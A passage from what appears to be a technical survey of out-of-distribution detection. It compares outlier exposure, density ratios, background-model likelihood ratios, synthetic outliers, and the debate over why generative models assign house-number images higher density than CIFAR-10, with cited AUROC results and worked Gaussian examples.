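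They tried two kinds of base images for CIFAR-10. The first were random square crops of the training images, 16 to 30 pixels wide, enlarged to 32 pixels. These crops keep the edges and textures of the originals but often lose the shape of the whole object. The second were 300,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. In both cases, they added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to the base images and the in-distribution images, which made the AUROC much steadier during training.

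They also mixed the in-distribution images themselves into the base. If these make up a share w of the base, the density ratio becomes

r/(wr + 1 − w),

where r is the ratio to the other base images alone. This is a strictly increasing function of r, so the ideal ranking stays the same. But the new ratio can never exceed 1/w. If training draws evenly from 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 300,000 others, w is 1/7, the ratio is at most 7, and the KL divergence from the data to the base is below 2 nats. Mixing in the data therefore narrows the density chasm, though Zhang and colleagues did it for another reason, to make sure that the base covers the data.

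The results for CIFAR-10 depend heavily on the base.

| OOD images | AUROC, large collection | AUROC, crops |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.547 |
| LSUN | 0.973 | 0.370 |
| CelebA | 0.965 | 0.583 |

Both bases work on house numbers, although a second comparison in the same paper gives 0.972 for crops. On LSUN, the crops do worse than chance, so the detector tends to score bedrooms and churches as more normal than CIFAR-10's own test images.

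Crops also give inconsistent results. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, they score 0.950 on LSUN, higher than the large collection, but only 0.385 on CelebA. Zhang and colleagues suspect that crops do not cover the full range of images with plausible local features.

An earlier method fits one PixelCNN to CIFAR-10 and another to 80 Million Tiny Images, then scores inputs by the ratio of their densities. By the equivalence proved above, this should rank inputs in much the same order as the classifier with the large collection. But its AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 0.635, compared with 0.859 for the classifier, so the estimation method can matter as much as the choice of ratio.

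### Overlap between training and test images

A detector trained on outliers from the test classes would have an unfair advantage. Zhang and colleagues used a cleaned part of the large collection that excludes images from the classes in CIFAR, LSUN and Places (a dataset of scenes). Their results on CIFAR-100 and LSUN therefore do not come from training on the test classes. The cleaning did not target SVHN or CelebA, and such a large set of web images probably includes faces.

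A subtler overlap remains because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, so the in-distribution, test and auxiliary images all share one source. This may help detection, and an experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues gives an indication of how much. They trained a network with one output that separated CIFAR-10 from auxiliary images and another that learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.948 with 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary set and 0.683 with OpenImages. On SVHN and CelebA, changing the auxiliary set made almost no difference.

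The two runs also augmented the training images differently, so the source may not explain the whole gap. The gap may arise because images from the common source resemble the CIFAR-100 test images more closely, or because OpenImages differs from CIFAR-10 in superficial ways that the classifier can use instead of the content. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that shrinking the two sets of images with different interpolation methods was enough to cause the second problem. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but failed to detect out-of-distribution images unlike those it was trained on. Most users will not have an auxiliary collection from the same source as their own data, so the result with OpenImages is the better guide to near-OOD detection in practice.

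### Outlier exposure

Class ratio estimation trains a separate detector, whereas outlier exposure changes the training of a model that already has another task. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the model's usual loss, computed on a large auxiliary set of real images or texts. For a density model, that term compares a data point x with an outlier x′:

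max{0, D + ln p(x′) − ln p(x)},

where D is the number of pixels. The term is zero once the outlier's log-density is lower than the data point's by at least one nat per pixel, so training does not push the two further apart than that.

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" first trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 as usual, then fine-tuned it with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing the pictures that also appear in CIFAR.

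| OOD images | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 |
| LSUN | 0.764 | 0.909 |
| Places365 | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 |
| Pixels set at random to one of two values | 0.442 | 0.565 |
| Mean of all eight tests | 0.658 | 0.837 |

The improvement is large, but the detector is still weak. When its threshold is set to catch 95% of the SVHN images, it also flags 87% of ordinary ones. An autoregressive model integrates to one whatever its weights, so the fine-tuned PixelCNN++ still defines a density. But it no longer estimates the data density, because fine-tuning with the outliers lowered the density it assigns to images that resemble them.

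The method also helps language models. Hendrycks and colleagues trained two on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. One predicts words and the other predicts single characters. They used Wikipedia articles as outliers, on which the models learned to make nearly uniform predictions. The mean AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.992 for the word model, with the average log-density per word as the score, and from 0.775 to 0.863 for the character model.

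The best-known version works on classifiers. The extra term trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes on outliers, and the highest class probability is the detection score. For CIFAR-10, this raised the mean AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978.

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out which score an ideal classifier of this kind would compute. Let P be the probability that x comes from the data rather than the auxiliary set, m the highest class probability if x does come from the data, and K the number of classes. The score is

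P · (m − 1/K) + 1/K.

A detection score that combines the output of an NCE-style classifier, P, with ordinary class confidence, m, can miss outliers that P alone would detect easily. Suppose a classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so for photographs of that side m is 1/K, where K is the number of countries, and the score is also 1/K whatever the value of P. If poker chips serve as the outliers, they score 1/K too, so the score cannot separate them from the half of the training images that show the common side.

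On CIFAR-100, class confidence accounts for nearly all of the detection performance. With CIFAR-10 as the data and OpenImages as the outliers, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.900, but a classifier trained without outliers reached 0.896. The outliers helped much more on CelebA, where they raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.999.

### Likelihood ratios with a background model

A third approach makes its comparison distribution from the data. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that an input consists of independent background and semantic parts. In a photograph of a shoe, the black surroundings are background and the shoe is semantic. The density is then a product of two factors, and the background factor can dominate it. In PixelCNN++ models trained on FashionMNIST, the log-density correlated with the share of black pixels at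 0.85.

Their method removes the background factor in three steps.

1. Fit a density model to the training data.
2. Replace a random 10 to 20% of the values in each training input and fit a second model of the same design to the result. The changes destroy the semantic content but leave the background statistics largely intact. A penalty on large weights can also keep this model from learning fine detail.
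3. Score an input by the first model's log-density minus the second's.

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

Ren and colleagues designed the method for bacterial DNA, because a system that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments will encounter many species that nobody has catalogued. They used fragments of 250 letters and treated ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 as in-distribution and sixty discovered after 2016 as out-of-distribution. They also trained a classifier to separate the original inputs from the altered ones.

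| In-distribution and OOD data | AUROC, density | AUROC, ratio of two models | AUROC, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.455 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 | not given |
| Known and new bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 | 0.635 |

In theory the last two columns should agree, because an ideal classifier ranks inputs in the same order as the exact ratio. Ren and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned features that reveal altered pixels but help little with other inputs. A density chasm would have this effect. If each of the 784 pixels in a FashionMNIST image has a 10% chance of changing, the probability that none changes is only e⁻⁸³, so the two distributions can be up to 83 nats apart. Fitting two separate models avoids this classification problem. The weight penalty also deliberately makes the second model inexact, so the ratio that works only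 approximates the true one.

The result on SVHN is doubtful. When Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code and settings, they obtained an AUROC of 0.126 instead of about 0.93, and a classifier trained on the same two distributions reached 0.551. In practice, the method also needs some examples of outliers. Ren and colleagues chose the share of altered values and the weight penalty using a separate OOD set, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN test, although they report that simulated outliers can also be used to choose the share.

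### Do detectors learn only the outliers they have seen?

Critics of auxiliary data argue that a detector learns to recognise little besides the outliers it was trained on. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns of a bias towards the types of outlier seen in training. *BootOOD* (2025) considers near-OOD inputs the hardest case, because even a carefully chosen set of outliers may not match the fine distinctions the task requires.

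*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) demonstrates the problem in a small experiment. A network learned two classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and a third class for outliers, made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but often failed to recognise hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the two normal classes.

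The experiments of Bitterwolf and colleagues allow a broader comparison. Every row of the table uses CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, and the score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image is data rather than noise. In the last three rows, the network also learned the CIFAR-10 classes.

| Training noise | Random pixels | SVHN | LSUN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
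| Random pixels | 1.000 | 0.712 | 0.347 | 0.351 | 0.473 |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% of pixels altered | 1.000 | 0.551 | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | 0.386 | 1.000 | 0.373 | 0.651 | 0.552 |
| OpenImages | 0.999 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.683 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.948 |

The first three rows support the critics. A detector trained against house numbers recognises house numbers perfectly but tends to rate random pixels as more normal than photographs of animals and vehicles. The last two rows support the reply from Hendrycks and colleagues that large, diverse collections of real images do generalise. Both collections teach the classifier to reject random pixels, although neither consists of them.

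Hendrycks and colleagues also found that a classifier of house numbers became better at rejecting emoji-like icons after exposure to photographs of natural scenes; its AUROC rose from 0.964 to 0.998. The diversity of the outliers mattered more than their number. When they exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to 10, 30 and 50 CIFAR-100 classes, its average precision, with the OOD images as the positive class, was 0.785, 0.851 and 0.853 respectively. Using 50,000 pictures from the much larger tiny-image collection worked nearly as well as using the full set. Data distorted with Gaussian noise did not work as outliers, because the classifier quickly memorised the distortion.

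The noise's closeness to the data also matters, but it isn't enough. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, the detector got better at detecting the hardest anomalies but slightly worse at recognising plain noise.

A fair test of generalisation must use different outliers for training and testing. Hendrycks and colleagues require the two sets to be disjoint in the original form of outlier exposure, but *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) incorrectly states that this form allows some overlap. The 2026 benchmark takes its training and test outliers from different groups of datasets.

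In the experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, outlier exposure with diverse outliers improved detection on most tests of semantic shift but not on MNIST digits, probably because the digits look so unlike natural photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on images that showed the known classes with a changed appearance. Training a classifier to have low confidence on a wide range of images can lower its confidence on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, which most users would want it to recognise.

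The problem persists with larger images. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a test with 100 ImageNet classes as the data and 800 others as the outliers. Outlier exposure reached a mean AUROC of 0.858 over several OOD datasets, but its FPR95 was 69%, so most OOD images passed as normal. The paper's own method lowered the FPR95 to 64% but also lowered the AUROC to 0.808.

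### Synthetic outliers

Users without a suitable collection of outliers can generate them instead. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues found that generated outliers worked less well than real images. On CIFAR-10, outliers from a GAN gave a mean AUROC of 0.896, and further training on real images raised it to 0.972. Image generators have improved greatly since then, and several newer methods rely on them.

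VOS generates outliers without producing an image. It estimates the distribution of each class in a network's internal features and samples outliers from regions where that distribution is low (*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). Dream-OOD does something similar in a space linked to the class names, then uses a diffusion model to turn the samples into realistic pictures (*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, thesis, 2025).

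*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes training images close to the boundary between two classes, moves their features across it, and generates pictures from the result. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the average FPR95 by 29.64 percentage points compared with the best earlier method, from 40.31% to 10.67%. *GOOD* (2025) uses an existing classifier to steer a diffusion model towards images of low density, although the diffusion model's own training may limit the variety of outliers, as the paper acknowledges. *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina, 2025) generates single objects as outliers for an object detector. It performs only about as well as earlier methods, but a user can look at the outliers and see what the detector has learned to reject.

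Most of these methods must roughly estimate where the data are sparse before they can produce outliers there. Any error in that estimate carries over into the outliers and then into the detector.

Li and colleagues take their noise from the training data. They call the choice of noise a major challenge of NCE and avoid it with a flow model that estimates the density of an image given its nearest neighbours in the training set. Images from other neighbourhoods serve as noise, and a margin loss similar to the one in outlier exposure keeps their density lower than that of images from the same neighbourhood.

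In one test, one MNIST digit was normal and the other nine were out-of-distribution. The noise images showed the same digit as the data, so training included no outliers. Contrastive training still raised the mean AUROC from 0.621 to 0.801. The gain was largest for digit 0, where it rose from 0.402 to 0.800, while digit 8 remained difficult at 0.571.

### Noise for estimation and noise for detection

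The best noise for detecting OOD inputs generally differs from the best noise for estimating a density. The noise affects only the estimate's accuracy when the score is the log-density, but when the score is the density ratio, the noise is part of the score and should resemble the OOD inputs.

The aims of estimation and detection conflict most clearly when the noise has the same distribution as the data. Such noise works well for estimation, but it makes the true density ratio 1 for every input, so a detector that uses the ratio has an AUROC of 0.5 on any test.

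Statistically optimal noise can make a ratio detector fail in another way. For a Gaussian with an unknown mean, the optimal noise lies to one side of the data, so inputs far away on the other side look extremely normal. Suppose the data have mean 0 and σ = 1, and the OOD inputs come equally often from Gaussians with σ = 1 around −5 and 5. The log-density has an AUROC above 0.999, while the ratio detects only the group on the same side as the noise and has an AUROC of 0.5.

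## Whether low density means out-of-distribution

A detector that uses the log-density as its score works only if OOD inputs have low density, though it doesn't need noise that resembles them. This condition often fails for photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than their training images. Researchers still disagree about whether such models estimate the density badly or the exact density would give the same result.

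### House numbers above the training images

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a flow-based model, on one dataset and computed its average log-density on images from that dataset and from an unrelated one. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density.

| Training data | Training images | Test images from the same dataset | OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
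| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

The average log-density of SVHN images is about 2,290 nats higher than that of CIFAR-10 test images. The whole histogram of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher density, so a few extreme images do not explain the gap. SVHN scored higher throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged, and a PixelCNN and a VAE ranked the datasets the same way.

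Glow models trained on CelebA also gave higher densities to SVHN images than to CelebA images, and one trained on ImageNet gave higher densities to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet. But a model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than SVHN images. Under the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute SVHN's higher density to its narrower spread of pixel values. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For example, if the model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the OOD inputs have the same mean but σ = 0.5 in each dimension, their average log-density is 0.375 nats per dimension higher than that of the model's own samples, or 1,152 nats in total. For flows that stretch space equally at every input, an approximate formula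 predicts that SVHN will score higher than CIFAR-10 whatever the flow's parameters. As the formula suggests, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the density the model assigned to both datasets. However, the formula describes a kind of model and does not establish how the true density of CIFAR-10 behaves.

### What carries over to NCE

Nalisnick and colleagues trained all these models by maximum likelihood, not by NCE. If house numbers really have a high density under the distribution that produced CIFAR-10, NCE has the same problem, because with unlimited samples that same density maximizes the NCE objective.

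If the high values are estimation errors, NCE may or may not repeat them. An energy-based model doesn't have the architectural restrictions of a flow, so it avoids one possible source of error. But Gaussian noise and slightly perturbed photographs of animals don't include house numbers, so training does not directly lower the density of house numbers. The little direct evidence is discouraging, since most of Elflein's models trained by conditional NCE also ranked nearly all house numbers above CIFAR-10 images.

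### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even an exact density cannot guarantee detection. Their argument has four steps.

1. The numbers that reach a detector are only one representation of an object. A computer can store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and brightness, and can convert one into the other without losing information.
2. Whether the object is an anomaly does not depend on the representation. With unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should therefore give the same verdict after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates.
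3. The density does depend on the representation. If z = f(x), then p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x, and stretching spreads the data more thinly.
4. A density threshold can therefore flag an object in one representation and accept it in another, even if both densities are exact.

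In an extreme case, the change of coordinates is the data's own cumulative distribution function, Φ(x), which gives the share of the data below x. Let the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and σ = 1, and let z = Φ(x). The derivative of Φ is the density of x, so the formula in step 3 divides the density by itself, and the density of z is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. A threshold of 1 or less flags nothing and a higher one flags everything, so the AUROC is 0.5 for any OOD inputs. Only about one data point in a billion lies above x = 6, but after the change of coordinates an input at x = 6 has the same density as the centre of the data.

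The same construction works in many dimensions, one coordinate at a time. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the points almost any densities, including ones that reverse their order. Knowing the overall distribution of the new coordinates does not rule this out, because in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. It first makes the data uniform in a small region around the midpoint of the two points, then rotates that region. So a flow that maps images to a standard Gaussian does not establish which images are outliers.

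Nobody would choose such coordinates for a real detector, but ordinary pixel values are also a choice of coordinates, and cameras and image processing shape them for other purposes. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. The white pixels look like the anomalies, but their values occupy a volume a thousand times smaller than those of the black pixels, so both have the same density. A density threshold therefore flags only a particular dark grey.

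The argument is weaker for discrete data. Each number in a stored image takes one of 256 values, so a change of coordinates only renames the possible images and doesn't change their probabilities. The PixelCNN in the 2018 experiments assigns discrete probabilities and still gave house numbers higher probabilities than CIFAR-10 images, so the choice of coordinates cannot by itself explain that result. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this limitation but point out that the choice of how to divide inputs into discrete values is also arbitrary.

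### Why a ratio does not change

A change of coordinates divides the data density and the noise density at a point by the same Jacobian determinant, which cancels in their ratio. The table shows this for the Gaussian data above and noise with mean 0 and σ = 4, again with z = Φ(x).

| x | z | Data density in x | Data density in z | Noise density in x | Noise density in z | Ratio in x and in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
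| 0 | 0.500 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.0997 | 0.250 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.242 | 1 | 0.0967 | 0.400 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.0540 | 1 | 0.0880 | 1.63 | 0.613 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.00443 | 1 | 0.0753 | 17.0 | 0.0589 |

The ideal NCE classifier depends only on the ratio of the data density to the noise density, so its output for an object is the same in any coordinates. Multiplying by the noise density to recover the data density makes the result depend on the coordinates again. A density threshold implicitly compares the data with uniform noise, and which distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates. In z, the data distribution is uniform, so the density cannot detect out-of-distribution inputs there.

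A ratio therefore avoids the objection, but it depends on the noise. In the earlier example, where the noise had mean 3 and σ = 1, inputs around −10 looked extremely normal. Le Lan and Dinh accept this dependence because choosing the noise at least makes explicit what anomalies should look like. However, Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, think it is often impossible to find a suitable general dataset for the denominator.

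Another score is the size of the gradient of the log-density with respect to the model's parameters. A change of coordinates adds a term to the log-density that does not depend on the parameters, so it leaves this gradient unchanged. The score needs no noise distribution, but it measures how strongly an input would change a particular model, not how rare the input is.

### Where samples fall in many dimensions

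A second argument against the density threshold concerns the point of highest density. The standard Gaussian in d dimensions has the log-density

ln p(x) = −(d/2) ln(2π) − ‖x‖²/2,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The average of ‖x‖² over samples is d. In 1,000 dimensions, the log-density is therefore −919 at the origin and −1,419 for an average sample, a difference of 500 nats. The log-density of samples has a standard deviation of only 22 nats, so the origin is more than 22 standard deviations above the average.

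Samples nevertheless almost never fall near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. Their distance from it is about √1000, or 31.6, and fewer than one in 10²⁰ come closer than 25. A thin shell of radius 31.6 has about 10³⁰¹ times the volume of an equally thin shell of half that radius, while the density is only about 10¹⁶³ times lower. A density threshold would accept the origin as the most normal input possible, although samples would practically never look like it.

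Information theory has a name for the region where samples do fall. The typical set contains the points, or sequences of N points, whose average log-density is close to the average for the whole distribution:

| −(1/N) Σ ln p(x_n) − H | ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy, the average of −ln p over the distribution, and ε is a tolerance. For the standard Gaussian and a single point, the condition becomes ½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around the origin.

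*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that images of house numbers similarly have high density under a CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set, which would explain why the model never generates them.

### A test for typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test that flags a batch of M inputs if its average log-density is either too low or too high:

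1. Estimate H by averaging −ln p over the training data.
2. Draw many random batches of M images from held-out data, and compute how far each batch's average of −ln p lies from H.
3. Put the threshold at the distance that 99% of these batches stay within.
4. Flag a new batch if its distance is larger.

The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged. It also flagged 1 to 5% of batches from the training distribution.

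| Model and training data | OOD images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With ten or more images per batch, the test detects the SVHN house numbers that a density threshold accepts. Averaging over a batch helps because random variation between images cancels out, but all the images in a batch must come from the same source. A detector that protects a classifier usually has to evaluate each input separately, and even with two images per batch, the test misses more than half of the SVHN batches.

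The NotMNIST rows show that the test's performance depends heavily on the model. Under the PixelCNN, the log-densities of NotMNIST and FashionMNIST images have nearly the same distribution, so no batch size helps. The same overlap occurred when a Glow trained on CelebA was tested on CIFAR-10. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

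### Objections to typicality

Typicality depends on which property of the data one measures. Samples from a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian have a length close to 31.6, so the origin is atypical by length. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that the average of a sample's coordinates is also predictably close to zero. The origin is typical by that measure. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has the typical length, but its average coordinate is more than 30 standard deviations from zero.

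The choice matters on real images too. A related test uses the distance from the origin in the flow's Gaussian coordinates instead of the log-density. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it flagged 35% of batches of 25 images, while the log-density test flagged 100%.

Changing coordinates can also make the typicality test fail. If z = Φ(x) makes the density 1 everywhere, every point has exactly the average log-density, so the test never flags anything.

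Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that nothing about OOD detection singles out the typical set. They consider long sequences of ones and zeros in which each digit is a one with probability 75%. With 100 digits, the sequence of all ones is about 8.5 × 10¹¹ times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones, but only the latter belongs to the typical set. Replacing one typical sequence in the set with the sequence of all ones keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability. Being small and probable therefore doesn't distinguish the typical set from other sets.

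They also prove that any score that reduces an input to one number fails on some OOD distributions, even when the density is exact. For example, suppose the data come from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, and the OOD inputs are made by flipping the sign of the second coordinate whenever it differs from that of the first. All OOD points then lie in two opposite quarters of the plane, which is easy to see in a plot. But flipping a sign does not change a point's distance from the origin, so the density values have the same distribution for both groups, and the AUROC is 0.5 for both density and typicality. No detector can work against every possible alternative, so builders have to say which kinds of OOD input they care about.

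### The case for blaming the estimate

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are wrong and that the density threshold is sound for image datasets such as these. They assume that the process behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number. The true density at every house number would then be zero, and a threshold on an exact model's density would detect all of them. A change of coordinates could not alter this, because zero divided by the Jacobian determinant is still zero.

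Even a small error can make a model rank OOD images above real ones. Suppose the data consist of a million equally probable images and there are 100 possible OOD images. A model that moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability to the OOD images gives each of them a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any real image now has. The model still looks almost perfect by the usual measures, because the average log-likelihood of the data falls by only 0.0001 nats and only one in 10,000 samples is an OOD image.

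Volumes in image space differ far more than this. Glow needs 2.389 bits per dimension for SVHN images of house numbers after training on CIFAR-10, and 2.057 after training on SVHN itself. The CIFAR-10 model's density at a typical house number is therefore about 10³⁰⁷ times lower than the SVHN model's. If that factor held for every house number, the CIFAR-10 model would generate a house number about once in 10³⁰⁷ samples. Correcting the density it assigns to house numbers would not measurably change its likelihood on held-out CIFAR-10 images.

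Several experiments support this diagnosis. In one, Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST five times with each of two objectives. Ordinary maximum likelihood gave an average log-likelihood of −1,550 nats and an AUROC of 0.097 against MNIST. An objective that also lowered the likelihood of MNIST images gave −1,562 nats and an AUROC of 1.000. The same architecture can therefore represent a density that fits FashionMNIST almost as well and separates it perfectly from MNIST. This result does not show which model is closer to the true density at the digits, and the second model was trained on the images it had to detect.

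Other evidence points to the architecture. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and general-purpose transformations of images, which apply to house numbers as well as animals. Changing the layers of a flow improved detection but made the likelihood worse.

A model that is too simple for its data can also put its peak in the wrong place, as *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization (2019)* argues. For example, if the data form two tight clusters at −1 and 1, the best-fitting single Gaussian has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its peak is at 0, where there are no data. Zhang and colleagues add that maximum likelihood encourages models to spread out in this way because it heavily penalises giving a data point too little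 density. NCE shares this tendency because, as the model density at a data point approaches zero, so does h, and ln h falls towards minus infinity.

### What evidence would separate the two explanations

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood into a divergence and an entropy. If p is the exact data density and q the density of the OOD inputs, the difference in average log-density between data and OOD inputs is

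KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p).

The OOD inputs score higher on average if the data's entropy exceeds theirs by more than the divergence. Simple images such as house numbers have low entropy because their pixels are easy to predict.

Glow's results give rough entropy estimates of 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.057 for SVHN, a difference of about 3,000 nats per image. The dispute over this pair is therefore about whether the KL divergence from SVHN to the true CIFAR-10 distribution exceeds 3,000 nats. If the two distributions have no images in common, the divergence is infinite and the models must be wrong. But if the process behind CIFAR-10 produced a house number even once in 10¹²⁰⁰ images, with the same variety as in SVHN, the divergence would be below 2,800 nats, and an exact density would rank house numbers above CIFAR-10 images on average.

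No dataset can settle whether the two distributions are separate. If 50,000 images included no house numbers, that would show only that house numbers are probably rarer than about one in 17,000. NCE cannot measure the divergence either, because its classifiers' estimates of density ratios start to become inaccurate at around 20 nats. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the assumption of separate distributions untestable. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption and note that adding any Gaussian noise to either dataset would make the two overlap.

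Density is therefore a fragile criterion for this pair, even if the models are also wrong. It works only if the probability that the data source produces house numbers is far smaller than what would count as zero in practice. A density ratio with house numbers as the noise does not have this weakness, because it compares how common an image is in each source, so the low entropy of SVHN cancels out in the ratio.

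Researchers can tell the explanations apart when they know the true density. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow as the true distribution, drew 40,000 images from it and briefly trained a second Glow on them. In distinguishing these images from CelebA, the exact density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the second Glow 0.98. They take this as a reason to doubt that real image datasets overlap, because overlap would allow a wrong model to beat the right one. But the experiment also proves that this can happen. Because the "true" distribution was itself a flow, with a flow's errors, the experiment does not show whether the same happens with photographs. A more informative test would generate images from a non-neural process with a known density, and check whether recognisably different images score higher than the generated ones under that density.

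The success of typicality tests does not settle whether the models are badly fitted. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models (2020)* reports good results with a generalised typicality test and infers that the failures of the likelihood are not clear evidence of a bad fit. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may simply correct for a known error: if a model wrongly gives OOD images too much density, flagging unusually high densities will catch them.

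### The dispute since 2025

Recent work has mostly looked for ways around the problem. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images, which makes them less predictable. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from a very low value to almost 1 when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01. A detector cannot add noise only to OOD inputs, because identifying them is its task. Their method therefore uses a separate, pretrained network to compare each input with stored training images, and adds more noise to inputs that are less similar.

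This restored the expected order on ten pairs of datasets. But it worked about as well when the flow received only the noise. In that version, the flow measures only how much noise the method has added, and all the information about the image comes from the similarity comparison. The result confirms that Glow's density responds strongly to fine-grained randomness, but it is not evidence that density detects unfamiliar content. Kim and Yoon also cite the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues as showing that a perfect model can fail, but that paper shows this only for overlapping distributions and rejects overlap as an explanation for the image results.

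Two other papers use more of the model than its final density. *The Signal in the Noise (2026)* tests whether the noise vector that a flow assigns to an image looks like a draw from a Gaussian. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection (2026)* argues that one or a few numbers computed from the likelihood discard too much information. It compares batches by the likelihoods at every node of a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds a density from many simpler ones. Using more numbers catches some cases that a single score misses, such as the flipped Gaussian, but a detector must still combine them into one decision.

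The broadest critique, emphasised in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, is that the density p(x) alone does not determine the probability that an input x is OOD. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x). In the paper's example, the data have mean 0 and the OOD inputs have mean 2, both Gaussian with σ = 1. The exact data density has an AUROC of 0.855. A wrong model with mean −3, which is 4.5 nats from the data, reaches 0.921 because its density falls steadily towards the OOD side. This is the best possible ranking in this case, but finding it requires knowing on which side the OOD inputs lie.

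Experiments with image models also showed no consistent link between a better density and better detection. Among flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 rose and then fell as held-out likelihood increased. With its training loss as the score, a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet did very badly at detecting pictures of textures but reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals. Montazeran and Köthe found that, with the size of the gradient as the score, partly trained Glow models mostly detected OOD images at least as well as fully trained ones. These findings show that raising held-out likelihood does not reliably improve a detector, but they cannot show that an exact density would fail, because errors at OOD images barely affect held-out likelihood.

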